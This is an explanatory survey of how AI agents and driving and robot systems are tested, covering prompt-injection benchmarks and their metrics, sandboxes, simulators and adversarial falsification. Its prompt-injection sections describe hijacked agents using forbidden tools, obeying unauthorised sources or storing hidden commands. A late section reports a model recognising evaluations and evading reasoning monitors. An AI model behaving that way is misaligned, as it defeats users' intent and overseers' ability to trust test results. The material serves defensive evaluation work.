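Testers of language-model agents mostly count runs, because the requirements rarely have a margin in metres. For example, the security code either reached the stranger or did not. Debenedetti and colleagues use three measures in AgentDojo. *Task success without attack* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes. *Task success under attack* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and combining each task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 attacked cases.

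The attack success rate is badly misleading by itself. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks in which an agent must follow some of the instructions it finds along the way, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. They combined these tasks with attacker goals to make 560 cases. *Kairos* (2026) lists the published AgentDyn results for an agent based on GPT-4o, with and without a classifier that looks for injected instructions in tool outputs:

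| Measure | No defence | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 37.8% | 0.9% |
| Task success under attack | 55.5% | 0.6% |
| Task success without attack | 53.3% | 0.0% |

With the detector, the attack success rate in the first row is almost zero, but the agent failed all 60 tasks even with no attacker present. Li and colleagues found that filters of this type had trouble telling helpful instructions from malicious ones. An agent that ignored every request would have an even lower attack success rate, at exactly zero.

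*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the older benchmark InjecAgent does not measure task success, so its results cannot show whether a detector that achieves a low attack success rate also reduces the number of user tasks completed. *Kairos* multiplies task success without attack by the share of attacks that fail, which gives 33.2 per cent for the undefended agent and 0 for the one with the detector. A weakness of this score is that an agent that completes 80 per cent of tasks and falls for half the attacks gets 40 per cent, the same as an agent that completes 40 per cent and never falls for one, even though the second would be safer with access to a user's bank account. *CounterSteer* (2026) separately requires that a defended agent fail to act no more often than the undefended one.

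A weak model can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection has worked. The success rate therefore depends on whether an agent's failed attempt at that goal counts as a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) distinguishes a strict definition, in which the agent must complete the attacker's goal with the right details, from a relaxed one that includes unsuccessful attempts.

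Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Learning to Inject* (2026) counts a hijacked agent that completes both the user's task and the attacker's goal as a success under "utility under attack". AgentDojo's definition excludes runs with adversarial side effects, so the two papers' rates are not comparable.

### Checking the state, the tool calls or the transcript

Counting successes requires deciding whether each run met its specification. The most dependable automatic method is usually a program that inspects the final state of the environment. *OpenComputer* (2026), a test environment for agents that operate desktop software, compared such a program with a language model judge on 120 runs that human annotators also assessed. The program agreed with the annotators on 113 runs and the model on 95. The program could read the exact state of the application, while the model had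 to infer it from the record of actions and selected screenshots.

The final state can show whether the agent completed a task, but a safety requirement covers every step on the way. An agent could move a customer's money to the wrong account and then back again, leaving all balances correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such problems in τ-bench, which compares the final database with the correct one. Depending on the model, between 27 and 78 per cent of the reported successes were what they call corrupt successes, which hide a violation of procedure. The agent might skip a required policy check or tell the customer something it had made up, and still leave the database in the right state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) contrasts this with false success, in which the agent reports that it has finished but the state is wrong. A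 state check catches false success, which a user relying on the agent's report would miss.

Testers can check procedure with rules about the sequence of tool calls, such as a rule that the agent must always verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. Temporal logic suits such rules well, but it is difficult to write rules that allow every acceptable route. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded a correct sequence of calls for each AgentDojo task, which they used to place injections where an agent would find them. They scored the state of the environment rather than the sequence of calls, so an agent could take a different route without penalty.

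A language model can judge things that are hard to put into code, such as whether an agent's explanation misled the customer, but its verdicts may differ a lot from those of a rule. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule with a language-model judge on whether tool results supported the agent's answer in 1,917 runs. The two agreed 77.6 per cent of the time. However, the rule accepted only 20.9 per cent of answers and the judge 6.4 per cent, so they would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time even if each had accepted answers at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

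*AgentLTL* interprets this as the judge treating the rule as necessary but not sufficient. The numbers do not fit that explanation, because the judge and the rule would then have agreed on about 85 per cent of the runs. The judge must have accepted a fair number of answers that the rule rejected. Without human verdicts on the same runs, it is unclear whether the judge or the rule was right more often.

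In security tests, an injection strong enough to take over the agent might also take over a model that judges the transcript, so Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model judges. A reasonable approach is to use code to check the final state and firm rules about tool calls, and a model to judge only the rest. The tester should then compare a sample of the model's verdicts with human ones, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) does for model judges that assess computer-using agents step by step.

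### When an agent has left its authorised task

An attack can succeed without the attacker achieving a particular goal, for instance if the agent stores a false instruction and runs out of time before acting on it. Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Fence*, therefore defined a *security break* more broadly. A run counts as broken if its record shows at least one of the following:

- The agent uses a tool it has no permission to use, uses one in a forbidden way or exceeds its budget.
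- It gives a permitted tool a forbidden argument, such as a file outside its own folder.
- It takes orders from a source without the authority to give them, or acts under the wrong identity.
- It adopts a new goal without authorisation, or saves something in its memory that breaks a rule, such as a hidden command.
- It gives a wrong answer or cites the wrong evidence, and the record shows that the attacker's material caused this.

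The last condition separates attacks from ordinary mistakes. Puppala and colleagues set the thresholds before testing. Software labelled the clear cases, and two reviewers labelled the ambiguous ones. The reviewers agreed well on a sample of a fifth of the data, with a kappa of 0.81.

They used these criteria to compare eight kinds of agent, including AutoGPT and LangGraph, all running the same language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The agents researched 91 questions that required several facts. They planned, found sources, answered and then responded to follow-up questions, while the attacker gradually introduced 14 types of material into the same conversation. The average break rate ranged from 29 per cent for LangGraph to 51 per cent for AutoGPT. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the surrounding software. In support of this, removing persistent memory from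 two of the agents reduced breaks from poisoned search material and manipulated plans by up to 35 per cent.

The rates for individual attacks are less reliable. Puppala and colleagues report that direct prompt injection caused breaks in under 20 per cent of runs, but their summary table marks all eight agents as exposed to it, which requires a rate of at least 30 per cent. They also give two rates, 62 and 58 per cent, for attacks that make an agent run up costs. An agent can exceed its budget without an attacker, and they report no break rate for undisturbed runs for comparison.

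They also stress that 82 per cent of breaks were violations of authority or boundaries and only 18 per cent were wrong answers. The share of wrong answers is low partly because they count as breaks only when there is evidence that the attack caused them. The five criteria are more useful than the percentages because a tester can apply them to any agent that keeps a full record of its tool calls and memory.

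### Measuring reliability without an attacker

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how agents cope with ordinary variation and faults, leaving out attacks. They borrowed four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of failures. They assessed these with twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

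For consistency of outcomes, they run each of $T$ tasks five times, record the share of successes $\hat p_t$ and compute

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2 .$$

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. If approval is correct, that task contributes only 0.04 to the agent's repeatability score. If the agent wrongly refuses all five times, the task contributes 1, because the score doesn't measure correctness. Five runs are also so few that an agent that succeeded at random half the time would still average 0.2. Other measures compare the actions taken and the resources used across runs.

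Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes are reworded instructions, reformatted data and tool faults injected with a probability of 20 per cent. An agent that falls from 90 to 72 per cent scores 0.8, while one that stays at 40 per cent scores 1. For predictability, the agent states its confidence after each task. The main score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that confidence and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

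Severity enters a safety score,

$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}] ,$$

in which a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Rabanser and colleagues exclude $S$ from their overall reliability average because a rare catastrophe would disappear in it. The formula has the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1 per cent. Their separate counts of violations at each level of severity are more informative.

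They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. Over that period, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled tool faults and reformatted data well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The most recent models broke rules noticeably less often. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged these violations. Each benchmark used only one type of agent software, so other set-ups could produce different results.

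None of the twelve measures covers recovery time. An agent that notices a fault immediately and one that wanders for 30 steps before finishing get the same robustness score if both complete the task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends also measuring recoverability in systems that keep a memory or act on the outside world.

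## Building the test loop: simulators and sandboxes

A tester can only apply a specification to complete runs, and these require an environment where the agent's actions have consequences. For a car or robot this is usually a simulator, and for a language-model agent it is a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the software the agent would use. The environment has to react to the agent, and the tester has to be able to reset it, introduce disturbances at chosen points and log what happens, but each of these parts can make the test results misleading.

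### Reactions, resets, disturbances and logs

Most environments react only partly to what the tested agent does. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator from NVIDIA in which a small central program calls separate services to draw the camera images, run the driving policy and compute the physics. The images therefore change with the tested car's path, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. A recorded driver will not brake for the tested car if it cuts in, and may run into it if it waits where the car in the recording drove on.

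Simulated traffic that reacts to the vehicle being tested can also introduce errors. nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, can either replay the other vehicles or control them with a simple car-following rule. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) replayed the human drivers' own routes in both modes. The routes scored 94 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 80 with reactive traffic. The human driving was the same in both, but the reactive cars no longer behaved like the ones the drivers had been responding to.

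HUGSIM, another simulator, adds scripted vehicles to 81 per cent of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios a scripted vehicle steers to collide with the tested car. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the recorded human drive scores 0.88 out of 1 without these vehicles and 0.15 with them. A model that otherwise drives well may therefore score badly on HUGSIM because it failed to dodge a scripted vehicle.

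To measure the effect of a disturbance, the tester has to start the disturbed and undisturbed runs from the same state. Gao and colleagues checked this by applying an intervention that changed nothing, which reproduced the stored run exactly. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the game-engine simulator CARLA, is less repeatable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's Bench2Drive score varies by about 5 points out of 100 between random seeds.

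Starting a run partway through can also change its result. In AlpaSim and in Odyssey, a newer simulator, a car that starts at a junction does not always perform the same as one that has driven there. *AutoAgent0* (2026) explains that NavSafe-∞, a collection of hazardous driving situations, plays two seconds of recorded driving before each event begins. For a language-model agent, a full reset has to include its saved memory as well as the mailbox and files, or a false note from one run could affect the next.

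The points where a tester can disturb the loop determine which failures a test can find. A sandbox that only lets the tester alter tool outputs cannot show what a false memory would do. Parts of the simulator can also disturb the loop unintentionally. Most driving models output a planned path, and a separate controller turns it into steering and braking. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Lao Siji* that when a plan requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver, AlpaSim's controller also steers, which spins the car. This happened in 32 of 433 scenes when the controller received the model's plans unmodified. On Odyssey, one model passed half as many undisturbed turns with a controller similar to AlpaSim's.

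The log has to show which part of the loop caused a failure. In *LaWanle*, for example, a turn does not count if it ended because another vehicle caused a collision. Such exclusions are fair to the model, but they involve judgement and change the final percentage, so the tester should set the rules for them in advance, along with the rest of the specification.

### Early evidence on open-loop driving scores

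All this makes closed-loop tests slow and expensive, whereas an open-loop test needs only a dataset. Developers would save a great deal of effort if open-loop scores ranked models in the same order as closed-loop scores. Researchers have compared the two rankings most thoroughly for driving.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in the CARLA simulator. They compared each model's average squared steering error on recorded expert driving with the share of trips it completed when it drove by itself. Among the better half of the models, in a town they had not seen before, the strength of the correlation between the two measures was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Of two models with similar average errors, one completed most trips and the other crashed in every one. The model that crashed made a brief but large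 steering error in a turn, which averaging over many frames hid.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues also measured the error on images from two cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a car would see after drifting off course, so they test whether the model would steer back. The open-loop test became more informative because it included some of the situations that a model's own mistakes create.

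In nuPlan, Dauner and colleagues found that the rankings could reverse. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds, and the closed-loop score measures safety, progress and comfort over a 15-second drive. These are the results over 1,118 scenarios, with reactive traffic:

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 54 |
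| PDM-Closed, a set of rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, both combined | 84 | 92 |

The rule-based planner sometimes chose a different lane from the human, which counts as an error in open loop even when it is safe. The neural network predicted the human's path well, but in closed loop its small errors accumulated and it could leave the road. The hybrid uses the rules for the first two seconds of the plan, and the network corrects the rest. Since nuPlan's controller only uses the first two seconds, the corrections doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

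An open-loop test can even give a good score to a model that receives no images of the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on nuScenes, then the most common dataset for such tests. The network had no camera and received only the car's own motion and a navigation command. Its planned positions were on average 0.35 m from the human's, compared with 0.46 m for UniAD, a well-known camera-based model that also received the car's motion. Nearly three quarters of the data is straight driving, where continuing the current motion usually works. However, the small network's planned paths crossed the kerb more often than UniAD's, at a rate of 2.9 per cent compared with 1.6 per cent.

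### Simulating a few seconds

Later open-loop tests measure more than how far the model's planned path is from a human's. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives the model one recorded moment, from which the model plans the next four seconds. It then simulates the car following that plan and scores the result on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The test is still open-loop because the model never receives an image that its own plan produced.

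Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM results with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive and found a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. For distance from the human's path, they report a rank correlation with closed-loop results of −0.36 across seven models, although the figures in their table give about −0.14. The correlation should be negative, since a smaller distance is better, but either value is too weak to be useful.

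The rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive is encouraging but depends partly on including weak models. The three lowest-scoring models on NAVSIM are also the three worst on Bench2Drive, in the same order. Among the other five, the rank correlation is 0.6. SafeDrive, for example, has the best collision score of all eight on NAVSIM and ranks third overall there, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because they used a version of the Bench2Drive score that reports slow driving separately.

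They also cite work by Waymo, which found that within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures decline together in a regular way as data and computing power increase. This relationship does not hold between families. An open-loop score may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one model than for choosing between different designs.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, took the idea behind Codevilla's side cameras further, and their method became the second version of NAVSIM. The model first plans from a real recorded moment. It then plans again from several artificial viewpoints around the place the human driver reached four seconds later. These viewpoints vary in position, heading and speed, and a program renders them in advance from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The combined score is

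$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w_i \, s_{2,i}, \qquad \hat w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - \hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $s_1$ is the score of the first plan, which ends at $\hat x$, and $s_{2,i}$ is the score from viewpoint $i$, at position $x_i$. The weights $\hat w_i$ add up to 1, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly they fall with distance from $\hat x$. Viewpoints near $\hat x$ count the most, so if a model drifts left, its recovery is judged mainly from viewpoints on the left.

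Cao and colleagues tested this on 83 planners in nuPlan. The two-stage score explained about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent for the best single-stage test. However, nuPlan gives planners perfect knowledge of the map and the other vehicles, so this comparison did not involve camera images. The closed-loop runs also lasted only eight seconds, which left little time for errors to accumulate.

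### Simulators reconstructed from real drives

HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey close the loop with realistic images. They reconstruct a scene from recorded sensor data and then render whatever the car would see from its current position. *Lao Siji* compares models on all three and on the second version of NAVSIM:

| Model | NAVSIM v2 | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
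| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| openpilot | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

The rank correlation between NAVSIM and the closed-loop score is about 0.5 for HUGSIM, 0.1 for Odyssey and −0.6 for AlpaSim. With six models, none of these is statistically distinguishable from zero. Lao Siji and py123d_garage also had an advantage on AlpaSim, because their developers trained them in closed loop on scenes from the same collection. Still, the table does not support using NAVSIM to choose among the leading models, and the strong correlation with Bench2Drive does not seem to extend to these simulators.

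Closed-loop scores are hard to interpret. WA-JEPA and py123d_garage both score about 0.46 on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA passes 68 per cent of the turns and py123d_garage only 51 per cent. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that on part of HUGSIM, a model with no camera scored 32.2 per cent and a comparable camera-based model 36.4 per cent. A closed-loop test does not reveal that a model ignores the road if the route requires little interaction with traffic.

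The reconstructions are also accurate only near the path of the original recording. AlpaSim therefore keeps the tested car within 4 m of that path, according to *Argus* (2026), and its longer scenes last about 20 seconds. Such a simulator can show how a model leaves its lane, but not how it drives after a wrong turn.

### Why models that plan a turn fail to drive it

To find out what NAVSIM misses, Gao and colleagues scored each of 269 turns from the three simulators separately. On NAVSIM's own turns, the plans of four leading models succeed in 86 to 95 per cent of cases under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same models pass only 9 to 68 per cent of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator. The recorded human drives pass 88 to 100 per cent. When a model failed a turn, the car usually left the road, did not take the turn or stalled. Traffic was not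 the main problem, since the car hit no other vehicle in nine out of ten failed turns.

On HUGSIM, each turn has eight slightly different starts. On 23 to 41 per cent of the turns, most models passed from some starts and failed from others. Successful and unsuccessful runs looked much the same ten metres before the junction, but differed inside it, where the car's heading began to drift. Gao and colleagues then disturbed turns that three models normally passed. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance, towards the side a model was sensitive to, made it fail between a fifth and a third of these turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

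In the reverse test, they rotated each plan to cancel the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, and 36 of 71 failed turns then finished without incident. With rotations of the same size in a random direction, only 3 did. In the one-number model of a vehicle, these loops have a factor $a$ below 1 on the approach, where the driving models steer back after a deviation, and apparently above 1 inside some junctions. An open-loop test on the human's path would not reveal this, because the car is never 4 degrees off that path.

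Training results support the same explanation. Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot, an open-source lane-keeping system that was not designed to turn at junctions. Training on human driving raised its pass rate on AlpaSim from 19 to 51 per cent. A further stage based on DAgger, in which a program labelled states the model itself had reached, raised the rate to 76 per cent. Without those labelled states, the pass rate was 9 to 15 points lower on each of the three simulators, including the two the model had not trained on.

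A more direct remedy worked less well. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line at junctions during training and taught the model to return to it. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained for equally long without pushes. But it passed no more ordinary turns on any simulator, and passed fewer on HUGSIM. A tester who measured only recovery from pushes would have missed this and reported an improvement.

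Their results also show how much a ranking depends on the choice of simulator. Models with a home simulator (one on which their developers trained them or reported results) passed 64 per cent of turns on it and 36 per cent on the other two. A tester should therefore use at least one simulator that played no part in the agent's development.

### Robot tasks with small changes

Tests of robot arms are often closed-loop already, but the scenes can be too similar to the training data. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, asks a robot to follow written instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus*, one of two extensions from 2025 that changed the scenes slightly, varied seven things, including camera position, object layout, lighting and the wording of the instructions. Success fell from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent under modest changes to the camera position or the robot's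 starting pose.

Changes in wording did little harm, but further tests suggested that this was because the models largely ignored the instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* came to a similar conclusion. Success rates above 90 per cent on the original tasks fell to zero when it changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The models made the same grasping movement even when an unrelated item replaced the target object. A closed loop is therefore not enough if the policy can pass by repeating memorised movements. The tester also needs to change the task so that the correct action changes, and check that the robot's behaviour changes with it.

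### Sandboxes for language-model agents

AgentDojo shows how to build a test loop from ordinary software. Besides the office workspace, it simulates a chat service, a bank and a travel agency. Each environment is a set of data that the agent can read and change through tools, with 74 tools across all four. The data contains marked places for an attacker's text, such as the description of a bank transaction. Before each run, AgentDojo restores the original data and inserts the attacker's text.

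This design has practical advantages over a car simulator. It can be reset exactly, and its tools are real program functions, so the test doesn't depend on how accurately physics is modelled. Most of the remaining randomness comes from the language model.

AgentDojo's state changes when the agent acts, but little else changes it. If the agent sends an email, the message appears in the sent folder and nobody replies. In the standard attacks, the injected text stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas a real attacker could read a refusal and try again. Each task also starts from a clean state, so a false memory planted in one task cannot cause harm in a later one. These limits matter most when testing defences, because a filter that recognises a fixed piece of text may fail against an attacker who can change the text in response.

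Newer environments fill some of these gaps. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer and answers the agent's questions. The simulated customer can also make mistakes, which the tester has to separate from the agent's. *Agent-Fence* covers longer conversations through its gradual attacks, but only in research tasks.

Cyber ranges, which are isolated computer networks where attackers and defenders can operate, come closer to a live setting. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trained defending agents in a fast simulator and then tested them on a network of virtual machines that also contained attackers and neutral users. Most of the earlier work the paper found had tested agents only in the simulator, often because the simulator was too abstract for the agent to work anywhere else. Even this study used only one real network,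 so its results are little evidence of how the agents would do on others.

### When a result does not transfer

A simulator can hide failures by being easier than reality, or produce failures that would not occur on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem *false confidence* and the second *false alarms*. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them used more than one of the main kinds of measurement, which cover sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

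A simulated image may look realistic to a person but lack a detail that the model relies on, while an obviously artificial one may still lead to the right steering. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reducing one difference between simulation and reality does not establish that a simulated test and a physical one would give the same result. To check this, the tester needs to run a sample of the same scenarios in both and compare the outcomes. It also helps to record which parts were real, because a test can combine a real vehicle with simulated traffic, or real control hardware with simulated cameras.

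Software agents face a similar problem when the format of their observations changes. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) showed this in *ARENA* with agents that defend computer networks. They wrote a ransomware scenario as 11 events: five attack stages, three unrelated events and three harmless but suspicious-looking activities. They then converted the events into the formats of three common monitoring systems, Elastic, Splunk and osquery. The attack was identical each time, but osquery recorded a process and its network connection in separate rows, linked by an identification number.

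A simple rule-based agent detected all five stages in every format. It identified the responsible process each time on Elastic and Splunk, but only three times out of five on osquery. A second agent that matched the rows by their identification number got all five right, so the information was there. Counting detections alone would not have revealed a difference between the agents, but the first could not reliably have stopped the right process.

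The experiment is very small, and Barbieri and colleagues built the first agent without the ability to match rows, so its failure was no surprise. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8, which found all five stages on Elastic and Splunk but only one on osquery, where it exceeded the limit on how many records it should read. This shows that the problem can also occur in agents that weren't designed to have it, though one supplementary run does not establish how often such a model would fail.

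Their method is useful beyond security. The tester varies the attacker, environment, agent and rules independently and keeps versioned records of each, and can then replay a run and attribute a change in the result to one of them. The same approach would suit the email assistant. If the assistant resists an injection in one mail program, the tester can keep the attack and task the same and change only the layout of the messages.

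### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his review. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make good behaviour in a sandbox weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use, though neither shows that it behaved well only because it recognised a test.

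A sandbox often contains clues that it is a test, such as invented company names, a mailbox with few messages or an attack that appears in every task. Testers can remove some of these clues by using realistic data and mixing attacked runs with ordinary ones. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. That comparison is imperfect, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tasks that look most artificial may differ from the others in other ways.

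## Searching for the disturbances that make an agent fail

A simulator or sandbox only reveals failures in the runs that a tester tries, and a good agent may fail in very few of them. Testers therefore search for failures instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance. Since a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ determines the run $f(\mathbf{x})$, the search is an optimisation:

$$\min_{\mathbf{x} \in X} \; \rho\big(f(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

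Here $\rho$ scores the run, for example by its temporal-logic score or total reward, and $X$ is the set of disturbance sequences the tester allows. The failures the search finds depend heavily on $X$.

The tester first decides what the adversary may change, such as the wind, another driver's behaviour, the camera image or a tool's output. Altering an observation does not change the true state, so it can cause harm only through the agent's actions, whereas an adversary that controls another driver can cause a collision whatever the tested car does.

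The tester also has to limit the size of the disturbances. A limit per step caps each one separately, while a budget for the whole run lets the adversary save its effort for the moments that matter. A third kind of limit restricts how much the disturbance $p_t$ may change from one step to the next:

$$\|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon .$$

Limiting how much a disturbance can change from one step to the next suits a crosswind or a badly calibrated sensor. The limit does not necessarily weaken the adversary, because steady pushes in one direction can be harder to resist than alternating ones, as *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) points out. In the one-number model of a vehicle with $a = 0.8$, errors of 0.1 m take the vehicle up to 0.5 m off its path if they always go the same way, but no more than 0.1 m if they alternate between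 left and right. *TCRL* (2026) adjusts the limit according to the size of the previous disturbance, so that an attack can build up over time.

If the limit on disturbances is too generous, the task may become impossible for any agent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in training, where attacks that are too strong leave the agent nothing to learn from and attacks that are too weak do not make it robust. Testers face a similar choice, because they learn little about an agent from a failure that no agent could have avoided.

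Adversaries also differ in what they know. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the strongest attackers see the true state and the agent's estimates of how good each action is, while the agent sees only the altered observation. A real attacker may know much less, so such a test deliberately assumes a stronger attacker than the agent may face.

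Finally, the adversary may follow a fixed plan or react to the agent. In a simulator without randomness, a fixed plan can do as much harm as an adversary that reacts, because the search can predict the agent's responses. If the agent or its environment behaves randomly, as language models usually do, an adversary that reacts can do more harm.

### Lowering the score until a run fails

Engineers call the search for a run that violates a specification *falsification*. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that starts from rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search controls only the pedals. It sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced times over 50 seconds and the brake at three, and interpolates between those settings, so each candidate is a list of ten numbers.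 The simulator runs the candidate, and a monitor computes the score, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. The search uses the score to choose the next candidate, and stops when a score is negative.

One candidate has full throttle at the first three times and none afterwards. The car reaches 119.6, for a score of +0.42. The fourth throttle setting is at 25 seconds, so the throttle begins to ease off before the 20-second mark. With full throttle at all seven times, the car reaches 120.2 and the score is −0.21, which is a failure.

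The minimums and maximums in the temporal-logic score make it jagged, so most tools use search methods that don't need its slope. FReaK, one of the best tools, fits a simpler model to the simulated runs, calculates which inputs would score lowest in that model and tries them in the simulator. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead asked a language model, GPT-5 mini, for each new candidate. They gave it the names of the inputs, the recent candidates with their scores, and the moment when each score was lowest.

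The comparison covered 21 requirements from a 2025 competition. For four of them, the table shows how many of ten searches found a failure and how many simulations the successful searches needed on average. The competition allowed 1,500 simulations per search, while the language model had 100 per search.

| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
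| Car's gear changes | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Neural-network controller | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

The language model was best or tied for best on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six of them its first candidate always caused a failure, probably because it had learned in training that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. But it found a failure of the neural-network controller in only one of ten searches, while random sampling found one every time. Its smaller budget does little to explain this difference, since random sampling needed only 39 simulations on average. The language model also found no failures in the gear changes or the steam condenser, though FReaK made both fail in every search.

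### The most likely way to fail

Falsification pays no attention to how far-fetched a failure is. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E .$$

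$E$ is the set of failures, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of a disturbance in the current state, according to a model of normal conditions. They turned this into a reinforcement-learning problem in which the adversary chooses the disturbances and earns

$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

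The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failure, and it guides the search until the adversary finds a failure. The sum of the log densities is the logarithm of their product, so once the adversary can cause a failure, it gets a higher reward for finding a more likely one.

Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2018 it was accepted as the successor to the existing system, TCAS. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The prototypes were compiled programs that did not expose their internal state, so the search could not set that state directly. Instead, the search chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, and could return to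 any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start.

The search builds a tree of these seeds. In each simulation, it starts at the root and follows seeds that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried, occasionally adding a new one. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point and finishes the encounter with random seeds. It then uses the total reward to update its estimates for every choice along the way. Lee and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times for each two-aircraft encounter and 1,000 times for each three-aircraft encounter.

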